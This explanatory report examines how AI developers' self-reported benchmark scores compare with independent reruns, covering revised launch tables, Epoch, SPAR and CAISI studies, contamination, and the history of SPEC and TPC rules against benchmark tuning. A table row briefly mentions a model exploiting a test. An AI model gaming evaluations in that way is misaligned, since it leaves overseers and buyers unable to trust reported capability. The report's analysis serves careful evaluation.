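| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states false things as fact. The temporary figures look different depending on whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Astra's advantage over Sol shrank from 8 percentage points to 7.4, but the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7. OpenAI could therefore have described the revision as either a smaller improvement or a much larger one.

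Astra's mathematics score stayed the same, but its lead over Fable doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then fell to 14.6 because OpenAI changed Fable's score.

Other changes helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. Astra's coding score rose only from 57.7% to 57.9%. The published page also gave Astra a slightly higher ARC-AGI-3 score than a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists before the launch.

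OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Different teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which leaves plenty of room for mix-ups. The company also said the page's withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. It had first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason.

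Random variation explains some of the changes better than others. All the mathematics scores in the table are consistent with a test of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40. If that is right, Sol's score changed by one problem, which could easily happen between two runs. Fable's fell from 36 problems to 32 and then rose to 34. If OpenAI took Fable's score from a published leaderboard, as it usually did for rivals, variation in OpenAI's own runs can't have changed that score. OpenAI more likely switched to a different source or to a result from a different setting.

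The hallucination rates don't look like random variation either. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts and then returned to exactly their original values. A change to the questions or the grading, later reversed, would produce that pattern. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, gives so few details. Its chapter on hallucinations is about a page long.

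Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers, told Forlini that a company can rerun a test under different conditions very quickly, and that higher scores help its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because the model version, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

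The evidence fits haste better than a plan to mislead. Some changes went against Astra, and within a day OpenAI had fully reversed the most flattering one and partly reversed another. But even honest corrections can bias the results if a vendor looks for mistakes mainly where its product does badly. Suppose a table has 20 scores for the vendor's product, ten of them 3 points too high and ten 3 points too low, so the average is right. If the vendor corrects only the ten low ones, every correction is justified, but the average ends up 1.5 points too high. A vendor can avoid this by rechecking every row the same way, including the rows it wins.

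### Recomputing and comparing

If the vendor publishes the individual results, a reader can recompute the average with weights that match the intended use. The reader can also leave out the row with the largest gap and see whether the winner changes. For running times or costs, the most useful number is the mix of work at which the two products tie, such as the ratio of 100 runs to one in Smith's example. A buyer whose own mix is far from that point can ignore which average the vendor used.

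For a bar chart, the reader should find where the axis starts, then apply Fung's check by dividing one bar's height by another's and comparing the result with the ratio of the printed numbers. For a line chart, the end points matter most. If a rival's line stops early, the reader should look up how much power the rival can draw or how high its effort setting goes. If the vendor's line reaches the rival's only at the far right, the reader should include the price at that point in the comparison.

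If a chart has no error ranges, readers can estimate them from the number of tasks using the standard error formula. Some vendors give more detail. Anthropic states in a footnote to one Opus 5 chart that the scores average five attempts per task, so variation between runs affects those scores less.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many launch pages, and comparing the first copy with the current one takes a few minutes. The rivals' scores need checking too, because lowering a rival's score also widens the vendor's lead. The archive doesn't save every version, so anyone who relies on a table for an expensive purchase should save a copy when they consult it and record the date with every figure they quote.

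## What independent tests of AI developers' claims have found

An AI developer's self-reported benchmark score may come from a lucky run, a special harness or a version of the model that nobody can buy. Someone else can check the score by running the same benchmark on the same model. The reporting gap is the self-reported score minus the independent score. Two projects have measured this gap across many developers, and their results seem to conflict. The average gap was below 1 percentage point in Epoch AI's figures and 5 points in a later project's.

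### Eight models on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself, and looked up that model's published score.

| Model | Self-reported score | Epoch's score | Reporting gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
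| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps between developers' reported GPQA scores and Epoch's measurements was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The average gap is 0.7 points. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Excluding Mistral, the average is 1.1 points, and six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured. If developers' scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak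 evidence of a small upward bias.

Epoch's method could miss a moderate bias in a single score. It counted a gap as significant only if it was at least about twice the standard error, or 4 to 6 points for these models. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the method would detect a score inflated by 3 points about one time in five, and would miss more than half of 5-point inflations. So the eight results don't show that eight developers reported accurate scores.

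Much of that standard error comes from the choice of questions, which shouldn't matter here. Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, and an easy set would raise both scores. Two honest runs under the same settings differ only because the model's answers vary. Imagine a model that always gives the same answers to two-thirds of the questions and has a 60% chance of getting each of the other 66 right. Its score has a standard deviation of about 2 points from run to run. How large a gap must be to stand out then depends on how often each side ran the test:

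| Runs by the developer | Runs by the tester | Smallest gap that is statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 16 | 4.1 points |
| 16 | 16 | 1.4 points |

Epoch averaged many runs, but that couldn't reduce the uncertainty in a developer's own score, which would have been a couple of points if the developer ran the test only once.

Combining the models is more useful than testing them separately. If Epoch's standard errors are right and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the average gap between developers' scores and Epoch's runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points. An average bias of 5 points on GPQA-Diamond is therefore unlikely, at least for developers' best models. Epoch cautions that the result may not hold for other benchmarks. It treated its own scores as correct, so any fault in its setup would look like a fault in the developers' reporting.

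### 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks

Sam Donahue, a fellow in the AI safety research program SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks in *Close, But How Close?* (2026). Each pair consists of a developer's score and an outside tester's score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points.

Donahue compared existing scores and ran no models. The self-reported scores came largely from LLM Stats, a site that collects them from papers and announcements, and the independent ones largely from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's database supplied some of both. Matching the scores was difficult because sources may write the same model's name differently, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "gpt-5-high". SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model grouped the names and gave each match a confidence score.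 If its confidence was below 0.85, it repeated the decision three times, and the project accepted the match automatically only if all three answers agreed. Further checks covered the benchmark version and the test setup.

This procedure can inflate the average. For example, if it pairs a developer's score at high reasoning effort with an outside score at low effort, it produces a large gap even though both scores are right. Donahue's own audit of the project listed 27 methodological problems. The serious ones included a bias toward reasoning models in choosing which variant to compare, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and an arbitrary threshold for setting aside extreme gaps.

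The project's pages also contradict each other. The methodology page gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, for which the developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%, and describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average bias. But the average is 5 points, 25 times as large. A gap of 0.2 points may well be typical of individual pairs, though. The width of the 95% interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, and the home page describes the distribution as skewed toward large positive gaps. A few large gaps could produce similar figures. If four pairs in five had no gap and the fifth had a gap of 25 points, the average would be 5 points and the standard deviation 10.

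How the gaps are distributed matters more to a reader than the exact average. If a minority of very large gaps produces the average, subtracting 5 points from every self-reported score would be wrong for most scores, and it would make more sense to look for the few that are far off. A skewed average also depends heavily on which extreme pairs the project set aside, so the threshold problem is serious. The median gap would be more informative.

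Donahue found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. The home page gives a p-value of 0.29, while Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. But even if the pairs were split evenly between the two countries, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so one group could inflate its scores by 2 or 3 points more than the other without the study detecting it. The data don't support the idea that Chinese developers are uniquely untrustworthy, but they can't show that the two groups are equally reliable.

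### Why the averages differ

The gap between a developer's reported score and an independent result depends partly on the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools, so a developer has few settings to adjust. The harness, the software that runs the model during a test, matters much more when the model works as an agent. A study that includes agent tests should therefore find larger gaps than one limited to GPQA, even if developers are equally honest about both kinds of test.

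The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested some of the same models in 2025. On GPQA, OpenAI's reported score of 85.7% for GPT-5 falls between Epoch's measurement of 84.5% and CAISI's of 86.9%. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and both outside testers measured slightly higher scores. But on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 63.0% for GPT-5, almost 12 points below the 74.9% that OpenAI had reported on its set of 477 tasks.

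CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of its prompts, harness and token budgets. Some of the 12-point gap therefore comes from CAISI's testing rather than from OpenAI.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an even clearer example. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which recommends a particular prompt for mathematics. The prompt asks only for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt and found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who gave every model the same plain prompt would have measured a gap about as large as Donahue's average and might have concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated.

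The gap between a developer's reported score and an independent tester's can reflect both what the developer did to raise the score and what the tester failed to do. Donahue relied mainly on Artificial Analysis, which runs models in a standardized way and can miss settings that a particular model needs. But a developer that tries twenty prompts and recommends the best one also benefits from a selection effect. To separate the two causes, a tester has to rerun the model while changing one setting at a time, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. Neither Epoch nor Donahue did this in their comparisons.

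### How few scores anyone can check

Both studies cover only the small minority of scores that an outsider had also measured. Donahue started with 2,315 scores from LLM Stats and 5,031 from Artificial Analysis but ended up with 194 pairs, largely because most benchmarks appeared in only one source. Such a sample probably overrepresents popular models and well-known tests. Developers also have more reason to be careful when they expect an outsider to rerun a test, so the gaps may be larger among the scores that nobody checked, though these data can't show whether they are.

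In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs each had results from only one party. They then checked whether each result came with the minimum details needed to repeat it. For a simple test, these were the temperature and maximum response length. For a test of an agent, they also included the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the results, and the plan and limits were missing for every test of an agent.

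Developers reported less detail than outside testers. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where the database had a score from both, the outside testers' entries gave 16.6% of the required details on average, and the developers' entries gave 0.0%.

That zero probably exaggerates the difference. The database imports many results directly from open testing programs, which record their settings automatically. Some developers also state their effort settings and number of attempts, but a score copied from a launch page may arrive without the footnote that explained it. A buyer who consults such a database lacks these details whether the developer omitted them or someone left them out when copying the score.

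When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The figure doesn't show whose score was higher, so it isn't evidence that developers inflate theirs. The threshold also ignores chance, so some harmless differences on short tests will exceed it. Still, the disagreements suggest that a score reported without its settings can easily be off by more than the lead it is used to support.

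Independent checks are also least common for tests of agents, where they would help most. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on those tests, compared with 0.8% on safety tests.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected only scores that developers had published. Their data contain 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the more than 52,000 scores there would be if developers had reported every benchmark for every configuration. A typical configuration has about 15 scores. If developers picked those 15 benchmarks at random, two configurations would share only one or two. In practice they share more, because some benchmarks are popular.

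Lin and Lin compared the developers' results with data from Artificial Analysis, which covered 64.2% of the possible pairings of 605 configurations with 14 benchmarks. Even if all 14 are among the developers' 148 benchmarks, Artificial Analysis can have checked fewer than a tenth of them. Lin and Lin also found 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting protocols, and they had to correct errors in scales and settings before they could use the data. Such errors can look like dishonesty in a study that only subtracts one database's scores from another's.

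They also found that developers' scores on some benchmarks predicted fairly well how models would rank on others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.80. Self-reported scores are therefore far from arbitrary, but this result doesn't show that they are unbiased. Developers reported the scores on both sides of the comparison, and if one developer inflated all its scores by the same amount, those scores would still predict one another.

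### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Most reruns use only the benchmarks that the developer chose. CAISI (2026) went further with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded the model, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that its setup worked. It then ran nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance.

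DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI's tests put it close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Its results for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the difference arose:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
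| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |

V4 was level or slightly ahead on science and mathematics, but 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek had not overstated the score that CAISI reproduced, but its report made the model look better overall than CAISI's tests did.

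The simplest explanation for V4's results on all three tests is that it is weaker at these tasks and DeepSeek reported tests on which the weakness didn't show. Contamination could explain part of this, because PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public and V4 couldn't have learned their answers from the web, but V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. CAISI's harness might have suited V4 poorly on the agentic tests, but that wouldn't explain its result on ARC-AGI-2, which is a set of puzzles. DeepSeek's choice of tests needn't have been deliberate, and it could not have reported PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private.

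CAISI has an interest in the results because it is a government agency judging a rival country's products. It wrote two of the three tests on which V4 fell furthest behind, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. It also estimated V4's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Its overall estimate weighted five domains equally, so the three in which V4 trailed Opus counted for three-fifths of the result.

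Several facts suggest that CAISI's evaluation was fair. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it published a finding in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. ARC Prize, not CAISI, wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Epoch AI has separately estimated that Chinese models trailed US ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. That estimate covers many models over a longer period, so it can't confirm CAISI's eight-month figure for V4, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

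In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had described as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But the comparison with Anthropic's models did not hold up, at least under CAISI's conditions. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a difference of 19 points that is about three times its standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind.

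However, those conditions differed because CAISI turned off some of the safeguards on Opus 4.8 and two other US models to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. Turning them off makes sense for a government studying what AI can do, and it probably matters most for cybersecurity tasks, which the safeguards may block. But it means that even an independent test may not use the version that customers can buy.

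### Whether the rankings agree

A buyer choosing between models may care more about whether developers' scores rank them correctly than about the exact scores. LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares coding scores that developers reported with other evidence, such as verified benchmarks, public leaderboards and users' votes. For the 49 models with enough of both, the correlation was 0.79. Self-reported scores are therefore a decent guide to the rough order, but they account for only 63% of the variation in the other evidence, so models with similar scores may easily be in the wrong order.

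LLM Stats rescaled both sets of scores before comparing them, which removes any inflation that all developers share, so its result is compatible with an average reporting gap of zero, 5 or 20 points. The agreement between developers' scores and the outside evidence also varied by benchmark. The correlation was 0.81 for SWE-bench Multilingual, based on 12 models, and −0.04 for LiveCodeBench, based on 11. These correlations are very uncertain with so few models, but the large difference suggests that some benchmarks are much better guides than others.

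The site also lists average claim gaps by company, in standardized units. DeepSeek's was +0.45, Moonshot AI's +0.43, Anthropic's +0.05, OpenAI's −0.10 and Alibaba's −0.21. These averages are not a reliable ranking of the companies' honesty, because the DeepSeek figure comes from four models and the Moonshot figure from two, and a positive gap may mean only that a model is better at the tests its developer reported than at the ones users voted on.

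Moonshot's own benchmark results for Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, largely agreed with independent testing. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A day later, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. The two sets of results disagreed only about Sol, and 19 wins out of 35 is close to a tie. Publishing 35 results, including many losses, also left Moonshot less room to select favorable benchmarks than publishing five would have.

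### The same pair of drugs under different sponsors

A rerun measures one product at a time, so it doesn't show how much a developer biases the comparison with a particular rival, which is what buyers usually want to know. Medical researchers have a better design for measuring this bias, because drug companies have long paid for trials of their own drugs against competitors'.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed industry-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The three results in the title can't all be true if there is one correct ranking. A later review, *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, reports that the outcome favored the sponsor's drug in about nine out of ten studies. Heres and colleagues looked for causes in the doses, the choice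 of patients, the statistics, the wording of results and the repeated publication of the same trial.

A high win rate for sponsors is suspicious, but it doesn't measure bias, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they have a good drug, or may choose a weak rival for it. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both. To separate these effects from bias, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors.

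Trials of Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor are a simple example. Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor was more effective in 12. In three trials with other funding, Effexor was more effective in only one. Every trial compared the same two drugs, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which.

To measure the effect, Oostrom subtracted twice:

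sponsorship effect = (drug − comparator, when the drug's maker is involved) − (drug − comparator, when it is not)

In trials that involved the maker of paroxetine, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In other trials the rates were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 14 points. Subtracting the placebo rate from the drug rate removes anything that raises the response to both treatments in a trial, such as less severely ill patients. Subtracting the smaller advantage from the larger one then removes the real difference between the treatments.

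Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, the maker's involvement raised a drug's measured advantage by 49%. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, from a base of 39%.

The effect was 0.25 standard deviations when Oostrom compared trials sponsored by different companies, and 0.16 when the comparison was with academic or government trials. The difference makes sense because rival companies push the result in opposite directions, while a university has no reason to favor either drug.

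Selective publication seemed to explain more of the bias than how the companies ran their trials. Differences in dosage, length and patients explained about 4% of it, though the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. Sponsors were more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well. Oostrom estimated that about four trials had taken place for each one in the data. When Oostrom filled in the missing trials using the unpublished ones whose results were known, the sponsorship effect fell by about 90%. This assumes that the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones. Under a milder assumption about how many trials were missing, the effect fell by half. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, but other publishing norms were changing at the same time.

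AI has no comparable study, although developers publish the data for one in tables that include one another's models. A researcher could take two models, X and Y, and compare the leads their developers reported on the same benchmark. If X's developer put X ahead by 6 points and Y's developer put Y ahead by 2, the two reports would differ by 8 points. If each report favored its developer's own model by 4 points, X's real lead would be 2. An independent result would show whether the bias was equal.

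Copied scores would weaken this design. If each developer copies the other's published score, both tables will show the same two numbers and the tilt will seem to be zero, even if both companies have inflated their own scores. A researcher would therefore have to separate copied scores from reruns, which is difficult with most AI reports.

The 49% figure is not evidence about AI. Each drug trial recruits new patients, so results vary by chance, and a sponsor has a wide range to choose from. A model's results vary much less between runs on the same questions. However, AI developers can be selective more easily than drug companies can, because they can test a model on hundreds of benchmarks in a few days and decide afterwards which ones to publish.

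### What a rerun can't detect

Rerunning a benchmark can expose a lucky run, unusual settings, a false number or a change of version. A change of version was the problem with Llama 4 on the Arena and probably part of the problem with o3 on FrontierMath. But a rerun has to use the same questions, which limits what it can show.

Contamination is the clearest case. If a model has memorized part of a benchmark, it will have memorized it for the independent tester too. SPAR lists this among the known limits of Donahue's study, and it applies to Epoch's comparison as well. The full overstatement of a model's ability has two parts:

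self-reported score − score on new questions = reporting gap + (rerun score − score on new questions)

A developer might report 90% on a test where an independent rerun gives 89% and new questions of equal difficulty give 81%. A reader would conclude from the 1-point gap between the first two scores that the developer had been honest, which may be true. But the reported score still overstates the model's ability by 9 points. The 8-point drop from the rerun to the new questions is realistic for a badly contaminated model, since the worst-affected models in the GSM1k experiment lost about that much.

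A rerun also misses some other problems, so a tester needs additional checks:

| Reason for a misleading result | Likely result of a rerun | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer kept its luckiest run | A lower average | Run the test several times |
| The developer used unusual settings | The same score with those settings, a lower one without | Change one setting at a time |
| The model has memorized answers | The same score | Use new questions of equal difficulty |
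| The model exploits the test | The same score | Read a sample of its attempts |
| The developer left out unfavorable tests | The same scores | Choose other tests before seeing any results |
| The developer set up the rival badly | The same lead, if the tester copies the setup | Ask the rival for its recommended settings |

CAISI's procedure for DeepSeek V4 covers more of these problems than an ordinary rerun, and the order of its steps matters. Reproducing a published score first shows that the tester can run the model properly. If the score doesn't reproduce, the tester should look for a mistake before running any other test, because the same mistake might lower the result on a private benchmark. The private benchmark then measures performance that memorization can't explain. Nobody else can rerun it, however, so readers have to trust the tester much as they would otherwise have to trust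 the developer. A second private test by an unrelated group, such as the ARC-AGI-2 set in CAISI's case, reduces that dependence.

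## Rules, audits, licences and law

An independent rerun usually comes after a vendor has advertised its score. Competing companies can also agree in advance on rules that each must follow when running its own tests. Makers of processors and databases have done this since the late 1980s, and makers of AI chips since 2018.

### SPEC and the baseline run

Four computer makers (Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun) and a trade newspaper founded SPEC in October 1988. In *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, Dixit blames the earlier confusion on vendors' failure to agree on a standard set of tests.

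SPEC distributes its benchmarks as source code, so each vendor compiles the programs itself, and the compiler settings affect the score. By 1993 one vendor was setting 18 compiler options for a single program and using a different combination for each of the 20 programs in the suite. Some vendors used unsafe options, which could make a customer's own program crash or give wrong answers. SPEC's John Mashey compared such tuning to testing an ordinary car with a professional driver, a closed track and rocket fuel.

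SPEC responded with baseline rules, which SPEC describes as an attempt to keep "esoteric compiler technology" out of a general test. In the 2026 version of the rules, SPEC sets out the procedure as follows:

1. The vendor compiles all the programs in a suite that share a programming language with the same compiler and the same options. This is the base run. It excludes options that depend on a practice run of the program, and options that promise the compiler something about the code that it hasn't checked.
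2. The vendor may add a peak run, with options chosen separately for each program.
3. It runs every program three times and reports the median, or twice and reports the slower time.
4. It discloses the hardware, the software and every setting that differs from the default, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the score.
5. It may send the result to SPEC, where a committee that includes competitors reviews it before publication on SPEC's website.

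The base score is more useful to a buyer who will never tune a compiler, and the gap between base and peak shows how much of the performance depends on expert tuning. A vendor can publish a base score alone, but if it publishes only a peak score outside SPEC's site, it must supply the base score on request.

SPEC also allows scores for products that aren't on sale yet only if every component becomes generally available within three months of publication. If the vendor learns that the finished system will be more than 1.75% slower overall than the one it tested, it must publish a new result. OpenAI's o3 would have failed both requirements, since OpenAI released it four months after announcing its FrontierMath score and had changed the model in the meantime.

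Rivals do much of the enforcement. Any SPEC member can demand the complete result file behind a public claim, and the tester has ten working days to hand it over. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000 that turns out to come from 50 chips, and a competitor can then advertise its own score of 999 from 25 chips.

The system still relies heavily on good faith. SPEC employs no independent auditor and says it assumes the tester is honest. Vendors can publish elsewhere without review, and only those who submit results take part in the first 24 hours of SPEC's own review (SPEC, 2024). These reviewers are experts, but they can see only a rival's settings, not its compiler's internal workings. A common set of options does not prevent bias if the compiler itself contains an optimization for one benchmark, as Intel's did for 523.xalancbmk in more than 2,600 published results.

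SPEC also lets vendors publish estimated performance for a chip that doesn't exist yet, but not estimated energy use. It requires a label on every estimate, and its run rules give an example of a bad label, printed in light gray on dark gray on a poster three meters wide.

SPEC has lost founders mainly because other companies bought them, as happened to Apollo, MIPS and Sun. AMD and Intel still use SPEC's processor suite as a standard test, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*.

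### The TPC's auditors and prices

In the mid-1980s database vendors advertised their speed on an unsupervised test called TP1, which imitated cash-machine transactions but left out the network and the users. Shanley (1998) recounts in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that a group of researchers and engineers proposed a better test in 1985, but vendors deleted from it the requirements that slowed them down. Eight companies then formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988, which published its first benchmark, TPC-A, the following year.

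Unlike SPEC, the TPC uses independent auditors. The company that wants a result hires an auditor certified by the TPC, runs the test and writes a full disclosure report. According to *Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026), the auditor then validates the results and can ask for reruns or extra checks, such as whether the data would survive a failure. The auditing process also replaces the names of tables and columns in a query with random-looking ones, to stop a database from recognizing the query and using a stored plan for it. Anyone can challenge an official result. A technical board then investigates, the members vote, and the TPC removes a result with a serious violation from its list.

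The other important requirement is that vendors publish the full cost of the system, which today includes three years of maintenance. Without this TPC rule, a vendor could win any speed contest by adding hardware. TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999), for example, lists the auditor's name above an itemized price list. The rules exclude individually negotiated discounts.

The price shows when a winning system is expensive. In the TPC results for a 10-terabyte version of TPC-DS, the test in the Databricks dispute, a Tencent system from 2024 scored 1.8 times as high as a China Telecom system from 2025. The Tencent system also cost less than two-fifths as much, which works out to just over a fifth as much per unit of performance.

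Vendors soon learned to tune the price as well. According to IT Jungle (2004), early TPC tests let them simulate users but made them include the cost of the terminals real users would need, so they created special low-cost terminals. TPC-A required ten terminals for each transaction per second, and the highest score was 3,692. The price of that system had to include about 37,000 terminals, so making each one $100 cheaper would have saved $3.7 million on a total of about $18 million.

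### Oracle's discrete transactions

The TPC's biggest early crisis began with a feature in Oracle's database. In June 1992 Oracle announced version 7, along with much higher scores on the TPC's tests, including a rise from 153 to 315 transactions per second on one model of computer. Levine (1992), who worked for Oracle's competitor Tandem, accepted in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* that some of the gain probably came from real improvements, but pointed out that Oracle had also changed how it implemented the benchmark.

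The new implementation used an option called discrete transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database must make completely or not at all. The option postponed all the changes until the end of the transaction, which saved work but imposed limits. Oracle's documentation, quoted in a 1993 newsgroup post by Graeme Sargent, recommended the option for transactions that modify only a few blocks of data, change each block once, and avoid data that long-running queries are likely to need. TPC-A's only transaction fits that description closely. It is a bank deposit or withdrawal that updates three balances and adds a line to a log.

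In April 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, charged that Oracle had added an option to its database solely to inflate its benchmark scores. According to Tech Monitor, the firm said the option bypassed many of the database's integrity features and kept just enough to run the TPC-A benchmark. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC had all published results using the option, because they sold computers that ran Oracle's software.

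DEC also made a competing database, and its engineers were furious. One of them recalled in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007) that they couldn't think of a real application that could use the feature. The engineer conceded that every database, including DEC's, had features inspired by the TPC's tests, and that some of DEC's were fairly narrow too. DEC's rule was to add a feature only if some class of real applications could use it.

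Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley thinks this defence was partly justified. The TPC required commercially available software, and the option was part of Oracle's commercial product. Auditors had already approved some of the disputed results, and they could hardly have refused when no rule forbade the option.

In September 1993 the TPC therefore adopted Clause 0.2, which prohibits any product, technology or pricing "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" without a corresponding use in the real world. The clause took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test discrete transactions against it and had withdrawn all its results by October. The TPC also required a certified auditor to approve results before publication.

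The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions broke the spirit of the test. Oracle's withdrawal suggests the company expected to lose, or at least thought a defense wasn't worth the trouble. The TPC's clause is harder to apply than SPEC's 1.75% test, because it requires a judgement about a feature's main purpose. But it covers pricing as well as software, so it would also prohibit a terminal that a vendor offered only for the benchmark.

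### Fines and falling membership at the TPC

An audited result can still be used in a misleading advertisement. In August 2009 Oracle announced in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that its software on Sun computers was faster than IBM's system, and promised to publish the TPC result on October 14. *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009) explains that the TPC reprimanded Oracle because a claim must rest on results that are already public. The score Oracle published that October was about a quarter higher than IBM's, so the claim turned out to be true.

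TPC fined Oracle $10,000, according to CIO's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*. The advertisements probably cost much more than that. Ten years later, TPC (2019) still listed $10,000 as the maximum fine for each violation, with expulsion as the most severe penalty. Publicity may hurt a vendor more than the fine. A TPC spokesman told eWeek (*Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*) that the council had fined other companies before but had never made a case public.

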